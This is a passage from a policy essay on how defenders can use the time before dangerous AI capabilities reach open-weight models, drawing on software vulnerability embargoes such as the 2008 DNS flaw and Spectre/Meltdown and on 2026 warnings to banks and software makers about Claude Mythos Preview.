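| Building: find flaws, confirm them, write and test fixes | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
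| Installing | 4 weeks | 0 to 52 weeks, 26 on average |
| Finished | week 17 | week 13 to 65, week 39 on average |

The browser maker finishes just in time, and many of its users are protected sooner because it can release each fix when it is ready. A flaw it repairs in week 5 is gone from most computers by week 9. Some companies will get the fixes later, because Chrome offers a slower release channel to customers who can't handle an update every two weeks.

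The factory's fix is ready in week 13, but the factory can't install it until its annual shutdown. If shutdowns are spread evenly over the year, 4 in 52 factories, or about 8%, reach theirs before the window closes. The last factory installs the fix 15 months after the warning. Attackers can study the published fix while more than nine in ten factories still have the flaw, so publishing it may do harm for a while. The manufacturer therefore has reason to tell its customers privately first.

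The result also depends heavily on the length of the window. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, varying by capability. With a three-month window, no factory would be ready in time, while the browser maker would still have six weeks, instead of ten, to find and fix flaws. With 12 months, three quarters of the factories would be ready.

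But owners wait for the yearly shutdown mostly to avoid losing production. If NIST is right that an outage takes days or weeks to plan, an owner could book an extra shutdown for week 14 as soon as the warning arrives, before the fix exists. The shutdown would be expensive and the warning might be wrong, so a government that wants it done may have to pay. Engineers would also have to choose the few flaws that justify stopping a factory. Where the vendor has stopped issuing patches, an extra shutdown helps only if the owner uses it to replace the equipment or disconnect it from the network.

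Owners can also prepare for an attack that succeeds. Bernardi and colleagues' examples of remedies include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting an electricity grid. A grid operator can start a drill the day it hears the warning, even if nobody has found the flaw.

### Where preparation runs out

For some harms, defenders may find no specific defence however long they have to prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which has resisted every attempt at a vaccine. Research that helps people make such a pathogen does little to help defenders. They make the same point about nuclear weapons, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. In such cases, early access to a dangerous capability does little for defenders. General precautions are still worth taking, since masks and disease monitoring would limit an outbreak even without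 a vaccine.

Other harms exploit something the victim can't change, such as a voice or a face. A bank can change its procedure if a customer's voice is cloned, but a parent who might get a call in a daughter's cloned voice can do little beyond agreeing a family password in advance. Someone whose photographs are already online has even less defence against a stranger putting their face into a fake sexual image, because the image does harm even if everyone knows it is fake.

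Sexual abuse images are already a large part of the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that misuse incidents have risen sharply, particularly cyberattacks, "nudification" and other sexual abuse material. Bernardi and colleagues listed such images among the harms of open-weight models in 2024. Legislators can make creating these images a crime and platforms can prepare to take them down quickly, but neither can protect the photographs used to make them.

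### Is mass persuasion one of these harms?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, but held back the weights of its larger versions because it worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison fits, because a software maker that hears of a flaw knows what to repair, while nobody knew what to change to protect people reading online. They also see drawbacks in warning the public, as some people suggested, because constant suspicion is a burden and can make people distrust true information. Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University published a replica of GPT-2, partly to show that the delay was futile.

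Bernardi and colleagues list more measures for elections, without making claims about their merits. Governments can criminalise interference, and platforms can require proof that an account belongs to a human. Awareness campaigns, provenance records and detection tools could help voters recognise fakes. In extreme cases a country can rerun the vote, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done.

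Most of these measures deal with deception about the source, such as a forged video or a thousand accounts run by one person. Platforms and election authorities could use a window to prepare for that. The measures do much less about a chatbot that openly says it is an AI and argues well, or one that picks only the true facts that suit its owner. Detection doesn't help in those cases because nobody is hiding the source. A new election requires strong evidence of manipulation, which would be hard to gather from millions of private conversations. If voters come to believe that fakes can't be told apart from real recordings, politicians can also dismiss genuine evidence against them, which Bernardi and colleagues call the "liar's dividend".

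Defenders can therefore prepare, at least in part, for fake accounts and forgeries, but not yet for persuasion by open argument. Some people will doubt that such persuasion is a harm at all, since campaigns have always tried to change minds. Even if it is, no one has shown how to reduce it reliably without also restricting ordinary political speech, and a few more months before these capabilities reach open-weight models would not change that.

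## Embargoes on software vulnerabilities as a precedent

Defenders can usually repair a software flaw, whereas a persuasive chatbot gives them nothing to repair. Security researchers have therefore used short embargoes for decades. Whoever finds a flaw tells only the people who can fix it and keeps quiet until they have had time to do so. The better-documented cases show who knew what and when, and in one of them researchers measured how quickly people installed the fix.

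### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker and publishing it only after a fix is released or a deadline passes. The finder confirms that the flaw is real and writes a report that lets the maker reproduce it. If many companies' products share the flaw, the finder can go to a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts them all. Everyone who knows about the flaw then keeps it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the makers prepare fixes. Once the fixes are released, the finder publishes the details, usually with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

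The deadline stops a maker from ignoring the report. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, has a *90+30 policy*. It gives a maker 90 days to release a fix and publishes the details 30 days after the release. If there is no fix after 90 days, the team publishes anyway, though it may grant 14 more days to a maker that is nearly ready. The deadline is seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using. Other finders allow slightly different periods. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the industry convention as 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, and Anthropic follows it for the flaws its own models find.

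The extra time after a patch gives users a chance to install it. Willis (2025), announcing a change to Project Zero's rules, points out that a fix passed from one company to another protects nobody until users install it. The team therefore began a trial in which it announces that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so. The 90-day deadline stays the same.

Linux distributors, the organisations that package Linux and other free software for users, work to much shorter limits. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets the rules for the private mailing list they share. An embargo can last at most 14 days, and preferably less than seven. Members may use the information only to fix the flaw for their users and, in rare cases, to protect their own most essential systems. They can't warn their customers. To join, a distributor must have a record of releasing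 fixes within ten days of a flaw becoming public, because a slower distributor's users would gain little from a week's notice.

The security team for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has a similar limit. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, the team will hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or exceptionally 14, and only to allow for testing and large rollouts. This period starts when a fix exists, but the distributors' embargo starts with the first message to their list, so the kernel team asks people who find bugs not to contact the distributors until it has accepted a fix.

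### The DNS flaw of 2008

The domain name system (DNS) translates names, such as a bank's web address, into the numerical addresses that computers use. Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky realised that an attacker could quickly plant false answers in it and send people to fake websites. The weakness was in the system's design, so it affected products from many companies. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) recounts how Kaminsky telephoned Paul Vixie, whose organisation supported the most widely used DNS software. Vixie understood the problem in 20 seconds and asked him never to mention it again on an unsecured phone.

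CERT heard of the DNS flaw on 19 March, according to *Responsible Disclosure*, a case study that Faber (2008) presented for CERT. On 31 March a small group of experts met at Microsoft's offices and agreed on a stopgap that would make the attack far harder without revealing exactly what was wrong. Because a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes, the group decided that everyone would release on the same day. CERT then contacted about 150 vendors in two rounds, first asking who made DNS software and only afterwards sending the technical details.

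The flaw stayed secret for 14 weeks. On 8 July almost all the DNS vendors released their patches together, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public for 30 days. Some suspected he was promoting his forthcoming conference talk. Administrators complained that they couldn't weigh the danger of a flaw nobody would describe against the disruption of changing a critical system, and the patch didn't work properly with some corporate firewalls. According to a timeline kept by DNS-OARC, an organisation of DNS operators, a researcher guessed the flaw more or less correctly on his blog on 21 July, and a security firm that knew the details confirmed it by publishing a post it had written in advance. Working attack code appeared two days later, and by 30 July attacks had been confirmed.

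Faber measured how many machines still lacked the fix. Among home users, 70% were vulnerable when the measurements began, a few days after the release, and 47% after the first weekend. Servers inside organisations improved more slowly, from 62% vulnerable at the start to about 25% a month later, when patching had mostly stopped. Kaminsky gave his talk on 6 August, the day the Los Angeles Times' *Internet security flaw described as worst in 10 years* (2008) reported it, though CERT and DNS-OARC date it a day later. He said that 30 to 40% of the internet's name servers were still open to the attack.

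Faber concluded that the long private phase had added very little risk, and that the planned 30 days between patch and publication would have been enough. CERT had run the embargo, so it was judging its own work, and "enough" is generous when a quarter of the organisations' servers were still exposed after a month. The conclusion about the private phase looks sounder, because the secret lasted 14 weeks while 150 vendors knew it, but only 13 days once the public knew that there was something to guess.

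Early notice didn't make every vendor respond quickly. CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008), the official notice of the flaw, lists Debian, a Linux distributor, and Apple as notified on the same day, 5 May. It dates Debian's response to 8 July and Apple's to 1 August, after attacks had begun.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in the way processors save time by working ahead on instructions they may not need. They can let a program read other programs' data, including passwords. Jann Horn of Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Several academic and commercial researchers found one or the other independently that year and joined the same embargo. Almost every computer and phone needed some change, and the work involved cloud companies and the makers of chips, operating systems and browsers.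 The participants agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, more than seven months after the first report and far beyond Project Zero's normal 90 days.

Part of the repair gave the secret away because Linux developers discuss their code in public. Late in 2017, outsiders noticed that they were rushing through an unusually large change to how the kernel protects its memory. On 26 December, an AMD engineer wrote to the public mailing list that AMD's processors didn't need the change and briefly explained why. *The Register*, a technology news site, worked out the flaw from these clues on 2 January, and the companies published the next day, six days early.

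By then some of the people who had to protect users had barely started. The FreeBSD project, which makes a free operating system, said it had heard only in late December, whereas in 2008 CERT had given it nine weeks' notice. OpenBSD, a similar project, got no advance notice, and its founder, Theo de Raadt, complained that only the largest companies had. Intel later told members of Congress that it hadn't informed US-CERT, the government's cyber response team, before the news broke. CERT's first notice said that fully removing the flaw meant replacing the processor, but it soon changed its advice to installing updates. Later in January Intel asked customers to stop installing one of its fixes because it made some computers restart unexpectedly.

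The comparison with 2008 isn't entirely fair, because a processor is much harder to repair than a name server. But the companies that found the flaws and made the affected products also decided whom to tell, and they told their largest partners first. In 2008, CERT, which sold no products, had looked for vendors that nobody at the first meeting had thought of.

### What a deadline does to the maker

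Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu model the economics of these deadlines in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). A public body, such as CERT, sets a protected period, after which it publishes the flaw whether or not there is a fix. The software maker then decides when to release a patch. Working faster costs the maker money, and it bears only part of the losses that attacks cause its customers, so, left alone, it typically releases the patch later than would be best for society.

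A long protected period keeps attackers ignorant of a flaw for longer, but it also puts less pressure on the maker to fix it. If the period is short and the maker misses the deadline, attackers learn of the flaw before users can repair it. The best policy in the model is usually a shorter period than the maker would like, and sometimes the fix and the disclosure then arrive on the same day. More time also doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, such as switching off a feature, the public body can set an even shorter period, although this may increase the harm to users who can't.

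An embargo puts pressure on the software maker only if the maker knows the disclosure date and believes it will be kept. Its value also depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw on their own before that date, because secrecy doesn't protect users from an attacker who already knows about it.

### The chance that a secret holds

Suppose that somebody outside the embargo rediscovers the flaw at a constant average rate, once every m days. The chance that nobody has done so after t days is

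P = e^(−t/m)

The values of m in the table are illustrative, not measurements.

| Average time to rediscovery | 7-day embargo holds | 14-day embargo holds | 90-day embargo holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| 100 days | 93% | 87% | 41% |
| 10 days | 50% | 25% | under 0.1% |

A 90-day embargo adds little risk if rediscovery takes years, but even the distributors' two weeks are too long if it takes days. If only one finder in ten is hostile, the first hostile finder takes ten times as long to arrive on average, so the 100-day row applies instead of the 10-day row. The risk also grows with the number of flaws. A company that tries to keep 100 separate flaws secret for 14 days, each with an average rediscovery time of 1,000 days, has only about a 25% chance that all of them stay secret.

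The same formula can include leaks. If n organisations know the secret and each leaks it once every L days on average, the exponent becomes −(1/m + n/L)t. Adding a defender makes the embargo more useful but slightly more likely to leak. With 150 organisations that each leak once in a hundred years, and no rediscovery, a 99-day secret like Kaminsky's would hold about two times in three.

### What AI has done to rediscovery

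Large language models appear to have greatly shortened the time between one researcher finding a bug and another finding it independently. OpenSSH is the program that administrators use to log in to remote machines. In the notes to its release of 11 August 2026, the OpenSSH team reported "a number of cases" in which an AI tool found a security bug and a different researcher later found it independently (OpenSSH, 2026). The team inferred that adversaries could probably find such bugs too, and decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them for the next planned version. It gave no count or typical interval. Hackaday (2026) reported in November that the team had repeated the remark in the notes to a later release.

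Other maintainers were more specific about the speed in an April 2026 thread, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, on a public mailing list for open-source security. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it took to get a fix accepted. Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for several large projects with a 90-day limit, said the flood of reports was overwhelming their private handling. He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find what a language model had found, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws. Coopersmith (2026) observed that the kernel team and the makers of three DNS servers seemed to agree. One of the three is BIND, the software at the centre of the 2008 embargo.

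The Linux kernel team changed its rules for handling security bugs in May. Peisach (2026), in *Documentation*, a discussion of the new wording, quotes Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, proposing that any security bug found by AI should count as public. Under the new rules, people should treat such bugs as public because several researchers tend to find them at once, "often on the same day". People reporting a bug should still withhold the code that triggers it and offer that code to the maintainers privately.

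One participant in the thread, whom Bachmeyer (2026) quotes, called this absurd. He argued that private reports let volunteers work at their own pace, while public ones add time pressure and help attackers. Tarreau (2026), who wrote much of the kernel's new guidance, thinks that embargoes "now play against security" because users stay exposed while insiders wait. His compromise is to release the fix at once and leave unnecessary details out of the description.

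These reports are good evidence about flaws that many people can find with tools they already have. They are weaker evidence about flaws that only a restricted frontier model can find, because people can only report duplicates of flaws their own tools can detect. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that generally available models could find large numbers of vulnerabilities but not the most sophisticated ones. Tarreau doubts that this limitation protects anyone for long. He argues that a determined attacker can run a small model many times, and that larger models only find the same flaws faster. If he is right, attackers don't need to wait for an open-weight equivalent, and defenders have less time to find flaws than the lag between models suggests. Nobody in the thread had tested his claim by running both kinds of model on the same code.

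### From one flaw to a general capability

Everyone inside an embargo can plan for its end date. The open-weight lag ends when another developer publishes a model, and that developer has no obligation to the defenders. A software maker can't treat an average lag of four months as a deadline in Arora, Telang and Xu's sense, because nobody will enforce it, and a manager who wants to postpone the work can hope the lag will be six. Defenders can set their own date near the short end of the estimates, but a regulator, a customer or their own management would have to press them to meet it.

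Kaminsky's flaw also took 20 seconds to explain and had one stopgap that every vendor could apply. A model that is good at finding flaws gives each software maker a different list of problems, most of them unknown until somebody runs the model. A joint release day is of little use when the makers are fixing unrelated flaws, but it still helps when many products share a flaw, because the first patch endangers everyone who doesn't have one yet.

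AI developers can also hide much less. The 2008 group hid what the flaw was, but a developer that wants to warn defenders has to announce what its model can do, and rivals hear the announcement too. The two students who copied GPT-2 during its staged release were responding to such an announcement. The weeks after 8 July 2008 are a closer parallel than the 14 weeks of silence before them, because once Kaminsky had said that a serious flaw existed, other skilled people knew where to look.

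The rules for choosing who gets early notice carry over better. The distributors' list is open to organisations that have shown they can act within days, which is a sensible test for anyone giving early access to a model. That test alone would exclude hospitals and water companies, so someone also has to reach defenders who depend on slower suppliers. In 2008 a coordinator with no product to sell sought out such defenders. With Spectre and Meltdown, the companies with the most at stake drew up the list themselves and left out some defenders.

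Disclosure deadlines also have to fit inside the window. Suppose a software maker receives a report on day 60 of a 120-day window. Under the 90-day rule, it can leave the flaw unfixed until day 150, a month after attackers get an open-weight model that may find the same flaw. Even a fix on day 100 leaves users only 20 days to install it, and in 2008 a quarter of the organisations' servers still lacked the patch after a month. The kernel's seven-day limit on holding back a finished fix suits such a window better, but it doesn't speed up the writing of the fix, which is where overloaded volunteers such as Stanley's need help.

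## How warnings travel from AI developers to defenders

Unlike a report of a single software flaw, a warning that a model can now find such flaws or imitate voices leaves defenders to work out how to respond. These warnings give defenders time to prepare only if they reach people who can act on them, early enough for those people to finish. In 2026 the warnings came through developers' own publications, government testers, industry groups and officials, and hardly anyone involved had a legal duty to pass them on.

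### What developers publish

Large developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing the tests they ran and the dangerous abilities they found. Anyone can read it, including criminals. If the model goes on sale the same day, defenders get no head start on customers who try to misuse it, but they still have time to prepare before an open-weight model catches up.

A developer can also warn people before a model exists, and Toner's buffer begins with this kind of forecast. OpenAI's score on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles it uses to test its models, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, the company then said that some coming models might reach the "High" level on its risk scale, at which a model could help with complex break-ins or attacks on unknown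 flaws.

But a hospital can't tell from such a forecast which of its machines are at risk. Jon Abbott, who runs the security company ThreatAware, responded that the best defence was still "nailing the fundamentals first". He was probably right, but the same advice would have applied a year earlier. A warning is easier to act on when it specifies who should change what, as when OpenAI advised banks to stop accepting voices as proof of identity.

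### What government testers add

AISI and CAISI can help defenders decide how much to trust a developer's claims. Mosk (2026) reports in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve a year earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result is weaker evidence of how the model would perform against a bank whose staff monitor its systems all night.

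Testing before release depends on the developers' cooperation. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, companies committed to letting the British institute test their models before release, according to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal by O'Brien and colleagues for a formal warning system. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said that testers sometimes can't easily reuse a test written for one company's model on another's.

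Testers can also estimate how long defenders have. In June 2026 Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. If that lag is counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between early September and early November. Managers can plan around these dates, but 58 days had already passed when Figueiredo's report appeared on 4 June.

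### Industry groups

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading AI companies, which can use it to discuss dangerous capabilities with one another. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies have been wary of doing so because they feared losing trade secrets and didn't know whether sharing test results would break competition law. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. This can prompt a developer to check its own models for something a rival has found, but defenders such as water companies aren't members.

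Other sectors have information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), which pass news of attacks and weaknesses between organisations in the same sector. FS-ISAC serves finance, Health-ISAC serves health care and MS-ISAC serves American state and local governments. These centres know their members, so they are well placed to turn a general warning into instructions, but they have to receive the warning first. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and MS-ISAC to explore how AI can help state and local governments defend themselves, which gives at least one centre direct contact with a developer.

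The White House ordered a similar centre for AI in 2025. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, could report only an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CISA (2025) had already published a playbook to guide voluntary sharing of incidents and vulnerabilities associated with AI systems. But a company could follow guidance like this closely without ever mentioning that its model is good at breaking into other people's software, because that capability is neither an incident nor a flaw in the model.

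Companies also hesitate to talk if regulators or opponents in court could use their words against them. In mid-2026 CISA created a new framework of councils for sharing information about critical infrastructure (Edwards 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Its charter omits the liability protection that the earlier council gave participants, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's security chief, says that industry leaders relied on that protection to speak candidly about vulnerabilities.

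### The proposal for a central coordinator

O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and concluded that the United States needed a single place to send warnings about dangerous AI capabilities. They modelled it loosely on coordinated disclosure of software flaws. A developer, contracted tester, government evaluator or independent researcher who found a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator in the American government. The coordinator would judge how serious it was and pass the report to a working group for that kind of danger, led by an agency that knows the subject, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear weapons. The group would check the finding and organise a response with companies and other defenders.

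The proposal would require developers of the most advanced models to report by set deadlines, and cites as a precedent a 2022 law with a 72-hour limit for reporting cyber incidents. Companies and whistleblowers would get legal protection. The coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. At first, most reports would come from five to ten companies.

Their main example closely resembles the later case of Mythos Preview. In it, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, who tells CISA, which confirms the finding and alerts the National Security Council. The developer tightens security around the model, and agencies work with the developer to find flaws so they can be patched. A year later, a hostile state builds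 a similar model and attacks, with minimal effect.

The good outcome depends on having that year and on infrastructure owners installing the fixes. Strait estimates that attackers could have a comparable open model in about half the time.

O'Brien and colleagues write that the plan can succeed if attackers don't know the capability exists, or if they know but can't get a model that has it. Keeping the capability secret is easier if few people are told, but a small utility can't act on a warning that only agencies and large companies receive. The coordinator could still get a patch to the utility without explaining why it mattered. Anthropic gave up secrecy when it announced Mythos Preview.

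Several of the experts also wanted the government to monitor models continuously. If officials respond only to sudden jumps, they may miss a capability that becomes dangerous through many small improvements.

### Capabilities and incidents in law

The United States briefly made it compulsory for some AI developers to report their models' capabilities. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the most powerful models to send certain test results to the Commerce Department. The requirement relied on a legal power that officials had mostly used for limited surveys of the defence industry, and O'Brien and colleagues doubted that this power could support a permanent scheme. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

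California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks with each new frontier model, and to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to that office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The EU AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Companies that sign its code of practice also agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model's risks before they put it on the market.

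Incident reports usually come too late to start a defensive window, because something has already gone wrong. Capability reports can come in time, but they go to a regulator or onto the developer's website, where defenders may not see them. A confidential report helps only if the official who reads it knows which banks or utilities to warn and is allowed to tell them.

### The warning to bank chiefs in April 2026

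On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury. People who knew of the private talks told Bloomberg that the two officials wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models and to take precautions (*Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, 2026).

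Anthropic had already discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. A memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), treats the meeting with bank CEOs as a result of those talks. It also helped that many of the executives happened to be in Washington for a meeting of their lobby group. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting with the CEOs on television within days. In Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), he says its purpose was to make sure the bankers "were aware" of the risks.

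The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs were among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase couldn't attend, but his bank probably needed the warning least. It was the only bank among Anthropic's launch partners, and Mosk reports that those partners were already using the model in March.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they received |
|---|---|---|
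| March | Launch partners, including JPMorgan Chase | The model |
| Before 7 April | US officials | Talks with Anthropic |
| 7 April | Heads of other very large US banks | A meeting at the Treasury |
| 7 April | More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software | The model |
| 7 April | Everyone else | Anthropic's public announcement |
| 10 April | Canada's major banks and financial firms | A meeting with the Bank of Canada |
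| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | The model |

The Bank of England also planned to meet bank and insurance executives, and its governor said the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open". By 16 April the Bank was testing AI risks to the financial system, according to a Reuters report that Mosk cites. It may not have had access to Mythos Preview itself.

There is much less evidence of what the banks then did. On 15 April Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to list their equipment, patch faster, check their suppliers' security, separate their systems from one another and improve their detection of intruders. It added that "None of these recommended measures is new". The warning gave security managers a reason to ask for money and staff, but little idea of which systems to fix first. Banks that later got the model could use it to find out. Figueiredo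 reported that by June a growing number of financial firms had access to it, and financial regulators were asking for more information about frontier models.

Several large American banks suffered outages in November. *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears* (Phillips, 2026), an Epoch Times article, quotes Bessent as saying that advances in AI had led banks to patch their systems and that this could cause "a glitch". He compared the glitch to feeling unwell after a vaccine. If he was right, banks were still making changes seven and a half months after the meeting, past the latest date that Strait's estimate implied. But Bessent was reassuring the public and gave no figures. Microsoft blamed its own outage that month on a months-old glitch combined with other factors, so the outages are poor evidence of how much patching anyone was doing.

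### What happens to companies that speak up

The US government's response to Mythos Preview may have made developers less willing to warn it next time. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), by Leicht and Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment, the White House asked developers in early June to share models voluntarily. Less than two weeks later it banned worldwide access to Mythos and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that a company that found dangerous biological abilities in its next model "might think twice" about telling the government if no law required it to. Their prediction rests on one episode, but a company's lawyers would surely raise the same worry.

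*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, sets up the voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified testing process to decide which models have cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can help choose those partners. The order rules out any compulsory licensing or approval.

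An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. In Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), the former White House adviser David Sacks welcomes the cut to 30 days because companies can fit that around their other preparations without delaying a release. The shorter period may also suit software makers and banks, who might otherwise wait for the government to finish before starting their own work. Sacks expects the scheme to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", which would leave out the gradual improvements that worried some of O'Brien's experts.

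The same order created Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House (2026) promised that Gold Eagle would handle flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". It is the closest thing to O'Brien's coordinator, but it mainly deals with particular flaws. A bank would learn from it that a program needs fixing, but might never hear what the next model can do. Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that officials wanted to stop companies wasting effort on the same flaws and have engineers from government and industry fix the most urgent ones. The officials wouldn't name the companies involved.

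SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) says Gold Eagle coordinates but doesn't direct companies to fix anything, and that the administration hadn't named an agency to run it day to day. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) quotes a lawyer who warns that a bank that reports its flaws to Gold Eagle could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to patch first.

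In October Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, found no sign that it included CISA, the agency infrastructure operators already deal with on cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues had argued for one coordinator partly so that people with a warning would know whom to tell. By the end of 2026 an American utility could look to its ISAC, CISA's councils, Gold Eagle or the new force, and it wasn't clear which would tell it about a new model.

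### Who heard late or had no way to check

Regulators classed every bank at the Treasury meeting as systemically important, meaning that its failure could endanger the wider financial system. Starting with these banks was sensible, but small banks had to rely on the press for information. The June order directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* notes that the order doesn't address whether such organisations have the staff to run these tools securely. *Gold Eagle Initiative*, a note by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, says that the clearinghouse wasn't open to the public and that its eventual users were unclear.

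Independent researchers, who look for flaws in other companies' products and are often paid for each one they find, didn't get Mythos Preview either. Mosk counts about 7,200 outside people and teams credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. Anthropic's terms also excluded firms controlled from China and Russia, such as Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky. Anthropic may have had security reasons for this, but Huawei and Lenovo have customers in many other countries who depend on the firms' ability to find flaws in their own products.

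Defenders outside rich countries could read Anthropic's announcement the same day as everyone else, but most had no copy of the model and no testing institute of their own to check the claims. Anthropic hasn't named the 150 organisations it added in June, so outsiders can't tell whether any are in poorer countries. The proposal by O'Brien and colleagues wouldn't necessarily have helped defenders in poorer countries, because it covers the American government. It suggests passing warnings abroad through the Five Eyes intelligence partners, bilateral talks or bodies such as the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls.

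These defenders still benefit from warnings that others receive. A bank in Nairobi can run the same operating systems and browsers as one in New York and get fixes from the same makers. But if its payment software comes from a small local supplier, a warning to Microsoft or Google won't get that software's flaws fixed.

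## Early access to Claude Mythos Preview for software makers

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations whose software many others depend on. Most organisations that heard about the model in April 2026 got only a warning. Anthropic wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this early access "gave defenders a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. It is the best-documented attempt to use a defensive window. Anthropic has published some of its partners' results, and Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London has compared the partners with firms that couldn't get the model.

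### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic hadn't trained Mythos Preview to find security flaws, but Mosk explains that the ability emerged as the model became better at reasoning about code and working on its own. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic used it to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool. Automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times without catching it.

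Earlier models could also find flaws, but they were poor at writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, quotes Anthropic's results from a test on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic forecast that many other developers would have models comparable to Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It had written in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model, so it could not safely sell its own. These safeguards are hard to build because a defender testing a system and a criminal attacking it can make the same request. Anthropic planned to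 test new safeguards first on a less capable Opus model.

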